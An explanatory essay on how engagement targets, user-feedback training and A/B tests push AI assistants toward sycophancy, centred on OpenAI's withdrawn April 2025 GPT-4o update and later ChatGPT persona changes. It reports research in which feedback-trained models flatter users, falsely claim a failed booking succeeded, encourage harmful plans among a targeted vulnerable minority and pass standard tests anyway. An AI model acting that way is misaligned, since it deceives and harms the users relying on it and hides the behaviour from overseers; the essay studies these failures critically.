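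### How much do people reward agreement?

The example assumes that users approve more of flattery. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) provided the best-known evidence for this. The researchers used comparisons from Anthropic's public helpfulness data, in which people had picked the better of two responses. They labelled the responses for features such as truthfulness and agreement with the user, then estimated how well each feature predicted people's choices. All else being equal, matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be picked, so people weren't choosing on agreement alone.

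The newest work, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), narrows this result. It examined the same Anthropic data and two other collections, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, using a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the effect varied between collections. The largest preferences for validation often came where the user deserved it, and people who prefer to be told they are right when they are right aren't teaching a model to flatter. The paper concludes that some parts of preference data create pressure to agree, depending on the subject, the user and how the company collected the comparisons. It also cites work by Cheng and colleagues that found more social sycophancy in preferred responses across four datasets, though the differences were small.

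Small average differences can still produce many bad cases. Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models, which are programs that learn to predict people's preferences, on questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. The corrections scored higher on most of the rest, so an average across all the questions would hide the problem.

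They then generated several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Generating more candidates made the chosen response more sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and more truthful on the others. These results match their theory fairly closely, although the researchers had planted the users' mistakes and instructed a model to write the agreeing and correcting responses.

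The 2023 finding therefore holds in a weaker form. Reward models trained on people's choices favour agreement on a sizeable minority of questions, and training can amplify this tendency, although people don't generally prefer flattery to truth.

Who judges the answers may also matter. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a reward signal will favor sycophantic answers more if the person who asked the question also rates the answer, since that person is likely to share the mistake. The learner who blames the examiner will probably like an answer that does the same, whereas a paid rater has no stake in the matter. If the conjecture is right, replacing hired raters with users' own reactions would make sycophancy worse even if the company didn't change any weights. This matters because users' reactions cost a company almost nothing to collect, but nobody appears to have tested the conjecture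 directly yet.

### Training on users' reactions

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company tried rewarding engagement on real users. The researchers used a language model called GPT-J and trained a second, much smaller model to predict how users would react to each response. For every message, GPT-J produced four candidate replies, and the app showed the user the one with the highest predicted score. The character people talked to was therefore made up of the replies predicted to be most engaging, although GPT-J itself did not change.

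Chai tested three versions of its scoring, each predicting a different user reaction. The first predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, the second whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the button that asks for a different one, and the third whether both would happen. Chai gave each version to a separate group of new users for thirty days and compared these groups with one whose app had no scoring.

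| What the scoring model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10 in 100 people would otherwise have been active on day 30, a rise of 30.3 per cent means about 13 in 100. Each day-30 figure is uncertain by about 4.5 percentage points either way, so the gap between 12.1 and 24.7 per cent is probably real, but the gap between 24.7 and 30.3 per cent is less certain.

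The version that lengthened conversations most did least to bring people back, so session length and return rate evidently don't measure the same thing. A company that judged its persona by session length would have chosen that version and lost users it could have kept. The result also suggests that engagement metrics aren't all equally harmful, since whether people accept a reply at least roughly measures whether they found it good.

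In Chai's experiment, Irvine and colleagues measured conversation length, retries, ratings and return visits, but not flattery, flirting or how users felt. The winning replies might have been more affectionate or clingy, or simply better written. Conversations became about 3 per cent shorter when Chai delayed replies by one second, so things unrelated to personality also affect the metrics. The paper is rough in places, with the letter X where some figures should be, and its model, GPT-J, is primitive by current standards. But it is a rare public account of a company testing engagement rewards on live users and reporting how many came back.

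In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a model might learn if it were trained directly on users' approval. They had another language model play the users, because training a possibly manipulative model on real people would be unethical and expensive. The simulated users gave the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, the researchers trained the assistant, a small Llama model from Meta, to produce more responses like those the simulated users had approved.

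The assistant had been safety-trained and behaved almost entirely well at first, but it changed within a few rounds. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or act violently. When a flight booking failed and the user couldn't see the error, it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with extreme views. Larger models in Google's Gemma family also learned harmful behaviour in the same settings.

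Not everyone rewards bad advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a group of users in which only 2 per cent would do so. The assistant learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else suitable advice. In the main version, the descriptions suggested that these users were gullible or overdependent, which made them easier to recognise, but the result held when the researchers removed those hints.

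A product can therefore have a default persona that seems sensible to nearly everyone and a much worse one for a few people, without anyone having changed a setting. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the difference. Adding safety examples, even until they made up 75 per cent of the training data, barely helped with the therapy conversations, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking task, though, the assistant stopped lying but began talking people out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

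The researchers designed their settings to reward harmful behaviour, so the experiment shows what can happen but not how often it does. The results also come from small models from 2024. But a later mathematical analysis by Shapira and colleagues makes the basic mechanism more credible. If users in some identifiable group reward agreement and others don't, training will push the model's behaviour in different directions for the two groups.

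### Choosing among finished versions

A company can keep engagement out of training and still let it shape the persona through A/B tests. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it tests a promising model on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and "usage patterns". It didn't say which patterns, or how much each one counts towards a launch.

Suppose a company compares versions of its assistant by how many users return within a week. The current version solves 80 per cent of the problems people bring and agrees with 10 per cent of their mistaken views, and 57 per cent of its users return. Assume that solving another 10 per cent of the problems would raise the return rate by two percentage points, and that agreeing with another 10 per cent of the mistaken views would raise it by one. Usefulness therefore matters twice as much to users as validation does.

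One team improves the model's mathematics so that it solves 82 per cent of problems, which raises the return rate to 57.4 per cent. Another team improves its memory of earlier chats. This version has more information about users' opinions and, as a side effect, agrees with 20 per cent of their mistaken views. Its return rate is 58 per cent. The company launches the second version and accurately describes it as an update to memory. If updates with similar side effects are chosen three more times, the return rate will rise to 61 per cent, but the assistant will agree with half of all mistaken views and solve no more problems than it did at the start.

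Validation spread because it came with the versions that won, just as a breeder who selects only for size may end up with bad-tempered dogs. Nobody in this case wanted a flattering model or rewarded flattery, and the team working on memory may never have looked at how much the model agreed with users.

Scale makes this kind of selection hard to notice. If an update makes the assistant agree with users' mistakes 12 per cent of the time instead of 10, a reviewer who reads a hundred conversations from each version probably won't see the difference. But a test with a million people in each group would reliably detect the resulting 0.2-point rise in the return rate. The company would then have firm evidence that the new version is better, and only a reviewer's vague unease to suggest that it might be worse.

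A company can guard against this by measuring sycophancy separately and refusing to launch a version that fails, however many users return to it. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it would start treating personality and other behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. This only works if the tests detect the kind of agreement that users reward, but Williams and colleagues' models passed the usual tests.

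### Goals for product staff

An engagement target can also change a persona without any algorithm, because people work towards the goals their employer sets. If a team's success depends on daily active users, its members will tend to suggest changes that bring people back. They might have the assistant end replies with a question, remember birthdays or greet people by name. They might also pick the livelier of two voices. Each idea may be sensible by itself, and the staff may sincerely believe it makes the product friendlier.

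Chai provides a modest example. Irvine and colleagues wrote that engagement and entertainment were the critical properties to optimise in a social chatbot. They first chose the text that would give GPT-J its style. Ordinary conversations made it bland, so they used novels and other literature, which made its replies more captivating. People whose goal was engagement therefore settled much of the character's manner through their choice of text, before they trained any model to predict users' reactions.

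Much less evidence is available about the large assistants. OpenAI's job listing for personality researchers mentions continued use, but that doesn't show that anyone's bonus depends on it. Internal targets seldom become public except through leaks, lawsuits and former employees.

### Can an assistant be warm without being agreeable?

Instead of rewarding agreement, a company might train its assistant only to be warm, on the reasonable assumption that people return to an assistant they find pleasant. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether this is safe. They had GPT-4o rewrite the assistant's replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to be warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models, ranging from a small Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and asked them questions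 about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the original models, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer and to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, so the warm models were least reliable with people who might most need an accurate answer. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics mostly did not fall, so a company relying on those tests would have missed the problem.

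Training can damage a model for reasons unrelated to warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth caused the damage. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had effects similar to those of warmth training, but smaller and less consistent.

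Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the training data on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and used it to train three small models. As a control, they also trained the models on the original replies, without changing the tone. The control models got worse too, often by at least as much as the warm ones. For example, the small Llama model's score on a mathematics test fell by 14 points after training on the original replies but rose by 2 after training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the decline to a mismatch between the long, casual chats used for training and the short factual tests.

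The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control on larger models with about a tenth as many conversations, so their training was less likely to damage the models generally. They also replaced the old ChatGPT replies with newly written concise ones, whereas Shi and colleagues kept the old replies, which may have been poor examples for newer models. Some of the original loss may well come from the training data, but that doesn't rule out warmth as a partial cause.

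Shi and colleagues' own follow-up contains some evidence against warmth. They built a smaller set of 4,803 examples that matched the tests better and trained two versions of each model on it. One was warm throughout, while the other was direct for mathematics, firm about mistaken opinions and warm for emotional support. Both versions now retained their general knowledge well. But on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the uniformly warm versions of all three models scored 9 to 23 points lower than the originals, and also lower than the versions with varied tone. In a preliminary run that used empathy as a reward signal, a small model became more empathetic but less honest and worse at recalling facts. This was a single run, but it is close to what a company would do if it trained for warmth directly.

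Researchers have also begun to score warmth and agreement separately. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who believes the earth is flat and has just been humiliated for saying so. A good assistant can sympathize with the user about the humiliation and still say that the earth is round. The researchers wrote 500 scenarios in which a simulated user keeps pressing the assistant over five messages. A language model then judged whether the assistant had given in or exaggerated, and whether it had acknowledged what the user was going through.

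In tests of eight recent models with an ordinary system prompt, the rate of sycophancy failures ranged from 26 per cent of the relevant scenarios (Grok 4.6) to 64 per cent (Gemini 3.8 Flash). All the models except Grok were rarely cold. Nearly all the sycophancy came after the first reply, as the user kept pushing, so single-question tests would have missed most of it.

A system prompt telling the models to put accuracy first cut sycophancy sharply but made all eight colder. Gemini's rate of sycophantic failures fell from 64 to 7 per cent, while its rate of failures to respond properly to the user's feelings rose from 5.5 to 42 per cent. The researchers then wrote a prompt asking for both firmness and proportionate warmth, and tried it on four models. Sycophancy fell by roughly half or more, and coldness stayed as rare as before or became rarer. GPT-6 Astra's rate of sycophantic failures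 fell from 27 to 8 per cent.

The accuracy prompt still produced the least sycophancy, so some trade-off remained. Pulipaka and colleagues had also tuned the balanced prompt against their own scoring rules, which probably made its results look better. Still, a company can avoid much of the trade-off between warmth and reliability by asking for both and measuring both. Warmth that comes from chasing approval is more likely to come with agreement, because a thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user liked the sympathy for the humiliation or the agreement about the earth.

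### When coming back is a good sign

Return visits can also be evidence that an assistant is doing its job. People go back to a good mechanic, and most users can tell whether their code ran or their letter got a reply. Staff who ignored return rates would have to rely on their own taste, which may not suit a billion other people as well. A drop in returning users can also reveal, before anyone complains, that an update made answers slower or less accurate.

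Evidence from web search gives this argument some support. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that when a bug made Bing's search results much worse, searches per person and advertising revenue both went up because people had to keep trying. They recommended judging the search engine by how often people came back instead. In Chai's experiment, rewarding replies that users accepted also increased return visits more than rewarding long conversations did.

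The argument that return visits show usefulness is strongest where users can check the answer themselves. If code doesn't run, the user will soon find out, and flattery won't fix it. But someone who asks whether to leave a partner, or whether an examiner was unfair, may never learn that the advice was bad, and may enjoy it more because it is wrong. Return visits also can't distinguish usefulness from validation in an entertainment app, where enjoyment is most of the point.

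Companies could tell whether people return for useful help or for agreement by looking at what they come back for, using data they already have or could easily collect. A learner driver who returns with a question about parallel parking has probably found the assistant useful, while one who returns every night to hear again that the examiner was biased probably hasn't got much help. Companies could also ask people a month later whether they were glad they took the advice, once the pleasure of being agreed with has faded and they have seen the results.

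An experiment would be more conclusive. A company could randomly assign users to four versions that combine higher or lower accuracy with more or less validation, keeping everything else the same. If return visits mainly measure usefulness, they should rise with accuracy and hardly change with validation. If validation increases return visits among people whose beliefs are wrong, the metric partly rewards flattery. The company would also need to report results separately for people who seem isolated or dependent on the assistant, since an average over all users could hide what happens to 2 per cent of them.

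## Did return rates change ChatGPT's personality?

The best-documented case of a company weighing return visits against its staff's judgement of tone is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT‑4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28 because it flattered users excessively. The company published two explanations within days. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in *The New York Times* that November, gives a longer account based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with OpenAI's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

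### How OpenAI tested a new model

Between May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT‑4o that focused on personality and helpfulness. For each one, engineers tested many small changes to the training separately and then combined them into a single model. As OpenAI described the process after the withdrawal, each candidate went through four kinds of check:

- Offline evaluations are fixed sets of test questions that staff run before any user sees the model. They covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness.
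- In "vibe checks", experienced model designers spent time talking to the candidate and judged whether it came across as helpful, respectful and faithful to the Model Spec.
- Safety evaluations looked mostly at what a malicious user could do with the model, but also at its answers on subjects such as suicide and health.
- A/B tests came last, once a candidate had been through the safety checks, and gave it to a small number of users.

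OpenAI could block a launch over a bad safety result, but it had no formal rule for blocking one over a bad personality, and no launch test for sycophancy. Vibe checks are meant to catch problems the other tests miss. They are easy to overrule because when they find such a problem, every other result looks fine.

### How return visits came to matter

Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, joined OpenAI in the summer of 2022 after working at Dropbox and Instacart. He told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company, which it later bought, to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues objected. They were used to judging their work by whether a demonstration impressed people, and asked why usage would matter.

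Turley has also given a more sympathetic reason for wanting data. In an interview quoted in Futurism's *What Obsession?*, he said his first hire after ChatGPT's launch was a data scientist, because every user told him a different story about why they loved the product. The share of users who come back each day or week doesn't show why they love it, but by April 2025 it had become an important measure of success for the product team, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

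Some OpenAI staff had worried about this earlier. Gretchen Krueger worked on policy research there in 2020, when the companion app Replika was using OpenAI's model and some Replika users were becoming dependent on their companions. "Training chatbots to engage with people and keep them coming back presented risks", Krueger told the *Times*. She added that OpenAI had foreseen some of the harm.

Users' reactions also shaped GPT‑4o through its training. In December 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that relying on user feedback had significantly raised the number of people using ChatGPT each day, which one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, reprinted by Mint). According to passages of the article quoted in a blog post by ziyunli, *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s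 Direction and Fend Off Google*, ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT‑4o on a distillation of their preferences. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily this way barely improved on internal tests of science or reasoning. But people liked the model, so engineers kept using the method in later updates, even though some colleagues warned that too much of it could make the model unsafe.

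If the *Journal*'s sources are right, OpenAI had found a way to make ChatGPT more popular without making it noticeably more capable. The sources gave no figure for the increase in popularity, and the person who described it is anonymous.

### The version called HH

For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT‑4o with slightly different training. They put the few that scored best for intelligence and safety into A/B tests. Users preferred the responses of one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily, four employees told the *Times*.

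The Model Behavior team, then responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the vibe check and said HH felt off, according to one of its members. HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI released HH anyway, and Sam Altman announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users began complaining almost immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

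People in the test liked a model that the public then ridiculed, probably partly because each test user saw only their own conversations. Being told that your idea is brilliant is pleasant until you learn that everyone else is told the same, and people could learn that only after the release, when they began posting their chats online. The critics may also have been atypical. OpenAI hasn't published any evidence that return rates fell that weekend, and two days would have been too short to tell. It seems to have withdrawn HH because the behaviour was indefensible, even though the average user may still have liked it.

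### Where the two accounts agree

| | OpenAI, May 2025 | Hill and Valentino-DeVries, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test | Users seemed to like the model | Users preferred its responses and came back daily more often |
| Hands-on testers | Some felt the model was "slightly off", but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy | Model Behavior objected to the flattery and discussed it on Slack |
| Decision | OpenAI launched because of the positive signals from users | Performance metrics outweighed the vibe check |
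| Cause of the flattery | Several changes combined, including a new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Training gave too much weight to exchanges that users liked |

The two accounts agree that OpenAI made the wrong decision. OpenAI wrote that it had to choose between good test results and "the subjective flags of the expert testers", and that launching "was the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer responding to OpenAI's explanation, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers' vibe checks.

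OpenAI and the employees differ on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style than about sycophancy. If the employees are right about the Slack channel, though, at least one team had named the problem before the launch. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy informally and the official test report didn't mention it. OpenAI also conceded that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT‑4o "for a while". Its rival Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, so OpenAI's lack of one three years later reflected its priorities more than any technical obstacle.

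The role of return rates is less certain than the rest of the account. OpenAI says only that its A/B tests include "usage patterns". Turley confirms on the record that the company tracked how often people came back, but the claim that HH scored well on daily returns comes from the four unnamed employees. The claim is probably true, since all four agreed on it and it is consistent with OpenAI's description of its tests.

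Even so, return rates didn't make HH flattering. Both accounts trace the flattery to training on users' ratings, which OpenAI believes weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI used return rates later, when it was choosing between finished versions. HH also did well on users' direct preferences, so OpenAI might have released it even without return-rate data.

In its first explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on "short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That would help if it means asking people months later whether the advice was good. But if OpenAI measures long-term satisfaction by whether people keep coming back, it is still measuring approval, just over a longer period.

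### What OpenAI put back

The version OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, dated from late March. In the public notes for that update, copied into OpenAI's forum as *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025), the company called GPT‑4o "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative" and said it now used fewer emojis. This description did not indicate that the model had also become more flattering.

OpenAI described GG as "more balanced" than HH. But Altman posted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. They report that OpenAI didn't go back to the version before GG because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding. The company therefore accepted some flattery to keep the other improvements, much as the invented company in the previous section did with its memory update.

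The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Reports like these gave OpenAI a strong reason to make its next model less validating, though they can't show how many of the crises such a model would have prevented.

### "Useful enough to come back to"

In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published on August 4, OpenAI wrote, "Our goal isn't to hold your attention". It said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do, and that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. ChatGPT began suggesting breaks during long sessions the same day. But OpenAI also said it tracks how many people come back each day, week or month, "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

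These positions are compatible because someone can visit every morning for only two minutes. Chai's experiment also showed that longer conversations and more return visits don't always go together.

The causal claim is harder to defend. If the four employees are right, HH brought more people back each day, and OpenAI decided that HH was a worse model. OpenAI said in the statement that it had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. It didn't say what those measures were, or which OpenAI would prioritize if they conflicted with return visits.

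### The protests over GPT‑5

OpenAI released GPT‑5 later that week and removed GPT‑4o from ChatGPT without warning. The new default was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Many users found it cold. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user wrote that GPT‑4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life".

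Within days, Altman promised to bring GPT‑4o back, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers. TechRadar's *GPT-4o and older LLMs restored for paid ChatGPT users* reported that on August 13 he announced a warmer personality for GPT‑5 that would be "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o". The change came two days later. *GPT-5 is now friendlier than before* (Gülen, 2025) quotes OpenAI's promise of "small, genuine touches like 'Good question' or 'Great start,' not flattery".

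OpenAI released the friendlier version on August 15. The GPT‑5 version with that date later met OpenAI's standards in only about half of its hard test conversations about emotional reliance. OpenAI hasn't published the same scores for the cooler model it replaced, so outsiders can't tell whether the added warmth lowered the score.

Altman told Platformer that OpenAI had "definitely screwed some things up", but that only "a very small percentage" of users had parasocial relationships, meaning one-sided emotional bonds, with a model. If so, those users alone may not explain why the company gave way so fast. OpenAI later said it had listened to some Plus and Pro subscribers, who wanted more time to move their creative work to another model and preferred GPT‑4o's style and warmth. These subscribers paid monthly and could cancel. Many others may have liked the warmth without having any relationship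 with the model.

### Code Orange and code red

In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 per cent before the end of the year. Four employees with access to the company's Slack described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Quartz relays separate reporting by *The Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI had declared a code orange to improve ChatGPT. Quartz's account corroborates the alert, but not the 5 per cent goal or the remark about the safer model.

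The memo is the clearest evidence that OpenAI gave its staff a usage target. It doesn't establish that anyone was supposed to meet the target by making ChatGPT friendlier, since a faster app or more users in India would also have helped. But Turley's complaint that the safer model wasn't connecting with people suggests that he wanted to fix its manner, among other things.

GPT‑5.1 followed on November 12. OpenAI made it more conversational and "more enjoyable to talk to", according to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025). Code Orange can't have started the work on a warmer model, because Altman had promised more warmth two months before the memo. OpenAI also says that feedback about GPT‑4o "directly shaped" both GPT‑5.1 and its successor, GPT‑5.2. The target may still have sped up the work or settled some arguments.

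OpenAI defended the change by saying that people often confuse warmth with sycophancy. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) pointed out that the warmer personality could be dangerous for isolated people. A month earlier, OpenAI had estimated that 0.15 per cent of its users sent messages suggesting heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in a given week. That is about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users.

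In early December, Altman raised the alert to "code red" because Google was catching up. Schechner and colleagues reported that he told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which meant relying more on the kind of feedback that had gone wrong in April. He apparently believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of that feedback and could now have the benefits. According to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, he also wanted the company to top LM Arena, a public ranking based on which of two responses people prefer. Tangermann concludes that OpenAI was chasing engagement even if it made its models more sycophantic. That conclusion goes beyond Altman's memo, which also asked for speed, reliability and answers to a wider range of questions.

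OpenAI had a commercial reason to look beyond intelligence. Big upgrades used to make usage surge, one employee told Palazzolo, Muppidi and Efrati in *How OpenAI's Organizational Problems Hurt ChatGPT*, but staff had noticed people reacting differently to more recent ones. Someone who wants a recipe or a polite email may miss an improvement in the model's physics, but they will notice if it becomes nicer to talk to. In a public statement that week, quoted in Axios' *The 3 things keeping OpenAI's Sam Altman up at night* (2025), Turley promised to keep growing while making ChatGPT "feel even more intuitive and personal".

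By February 2026, Altman was telling staff that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10 per cent a month, according to The Decoder. OpenAI had changed so much in the meantime that no one can tell from this figure how much warmth contributed.

### GPT‑4o's retirement and the models since

OpenAI permanently removed GPT‑4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, though some business customers kept limited access until April. The company said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The *Times* had reported hundreds of millions of daily users, which would make the number several times larger.

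The 0.1 per cent figure also understates how many people liked GPT‑4o's manner. Since August, only paying customers had been able to use it, and they had to select it themselves. Most people who had enjoyed it as the default could no longer choose it.

Users protested intensely, and some tried to rebuild the model through OpenAI's developer service, which still offered it. This time the company went ahead with the retirement. That is weak evidence against the view that OpenAI cares only about engagement, since a company that did might have kept the model to please its most devoted customers. The evidence is weak because, by OpenAI's own figures, very few people were affected, and the company had already put some of the warmth they missed into newer models.

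OpenAI also kept adjusting the default in both directions. On January 22, it rewrote part of the system prompt to make GPT‑5.2 Instant more conversational. On February 10, it updated the same model to be "more measured and grounded in tone". In May, it made GPT‑5.5 Instant the default, with more personalisation and fewer gratuitous emojis. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) noted that these changes could increase people's reliance on it.

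In late November 2026, OpenAI began moving ChatGPT's main chat tab to a specially tuned version of GPT‑6.2 Sol. *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (Levytam, 2026) lists the advertised improvements as understanding images, following instructions and researching on the web. OpenAI also set a retirement date for GPT‑5.6, whose fans called the replacement inferior, according to *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026). People can miss a model's abilities as well as its manner, so the complaints don't establish that GPT‑6.2 is colder. They do suggest that OpenAI still can't replace a popular model without upsetting some of its users.

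### What pushed the persona, and in which direction

| Pressure | Made ChatGPT warmer | Made ChatGPT cooler |
|---|---|---|
| Usage and preference figures | HH in April 2025, and possibly the models after Code Orange | No known case |
| Public complaints | GPT‑4o's return and the friendlier GPT‑5 in August 2025 | HH's withdrawal |
| Safety concerns | No known case | GPT‑5 at its launch |

In every known case, usage figures have favoured making ChatGPT warmer, as one would expect if people return to an assistant that pleases them. The record is short, though, and comes mostly from one bad year. Safety concerns were a reason to make it less warm, while users complained that it was too warm after updates that made it warmer and too cold after updates that made it colder.

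A more charitable account of the same events is mostly true. OpenAI released a bad update, noticed within two days, withdrew it and published an unusually frank explanation. It then made its default less validating, although this lost it some goodwill, and made it warmer again when customers asked. On this reading, the company was listening to its users, and return rates were one of several ways it learned what they wanted. But the quick correction in April depended on the flattery being absurd enough to mock. GG was also too flattering, by Altman's account, and OpenAI had released it a month earlier without a comparable outcry. An update that was only slightly too flattering would probably have passed every check the company had.

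The evidence supports the fairly narrow claim that in April 2025 OpenAI gave figures on what users liked, probably including how often they came back, more weight than its own specialists' judgement of tone. It doesn't establish that OpenAI set out to make people attached. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight states went further when they sued the company in October 2026, alleging that it used sycophancy to raise engagement and build dependency. Investigators may get better evidence, because a coalition of state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June for documents on user engagement, retention and sycophancy, as Tom's Hardware reported. The A/B results for HH, and whatever managers wrote when they approved it, would show how much return visits counted.

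### Other assistants

The makers of Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI and Grok publish behaviour documents and system prompts, but these don't describe a launch at which usage figures conflicted with a judgement of tone. An inside account of such a launch would be evidence comparable to that for ChatGPT. Anthropic's early test for sycophancy shows that the company was looking for the problem, but not what it would do if a more flattering Claude kept more customers.

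Chai deliberately rewarded engagement, but in a companion app. Meta did something partly similar with a general-purpose model. In April 2025 it entered LM Arena with a version of Llama 4 optimised for conversation, which was different from the version it released to developers. This shows a company adjusting a model's manner to win people's votes, though not to make them return.

Outsiders know about HH because its flattery was blatant, OpenAI published an explanation, and dozens of its employees talked to reporters. A rival could have made the same choice about a less embarrassing update, and its users would have noticed only that the assistant had become a little friendlier. The HH case therefore doesn't show that OpenAI is unusually driven by return visits.

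## Who decides whether an assistant flirts?

The flattery in HH came from training, as does much of an assistant's warmth. But somebody has usually made a decision about flirting, by approving a rule, writing an instruction or setting a price. Sexual content carries legal and reputational risks that a kind tone doesn't, so companies tend to have a policy on it even if they never discuss how many compliments an assistant should give.

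Most exceptions involve models that surprised their makers. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology, told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him. At the May 2024 voice demonstration, ChatGPT became so flirtatious that OpenAI cut the sound, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A model trained on human writing has learned how people flirt, so it may flirt even if the company never decided whether it should.

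People who argue about this often have different situations in mind. An assistant can flirt unasked, as when the learner driver asks about retests and hears that the next examiner is lucky. Only the company chooses that. An adult can also switch on a romantic mode, or pick a character sold as a girlfriend or boyfriend. Or a user can ask an ordinary assistant for role-play, perhaps by telling it to be a smitten driving instructor, and end the game by asking for something else. In these last two cases the user also makes a choice, but the company still controls much of what the character does next.

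### Replika's romantic upgrade

Replika, launched in 2017, gives each user an AI friend. In 2020 it ran on OpenAI's model. Artem Rodichev, then Replika's head of AI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that many users fell in love with their companions and that sexually charged exchanges were common. Replika then began charging for erotic messages. Steven Adler, who worked on safety and policy research at OpenAI, recalled distraught users writing in forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts.

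Some of Replika's customers were already attached to their chatbot when the company asked them to pay for erotica. Unlike a stranger buying erotica, they had to pay or lose part of a relationship they had come to depend on.

OpenAI's staff argued about Replika in memos and on Slack. Gretchen Krueger, one of its policy researchers, tested the model with questions about suicide and eating disorders and sometimes got detailed, disturbing guidance. Other employees thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together, though it isn't clear from the *Times* account which one ended the arrangement. In 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its models for "adult content".

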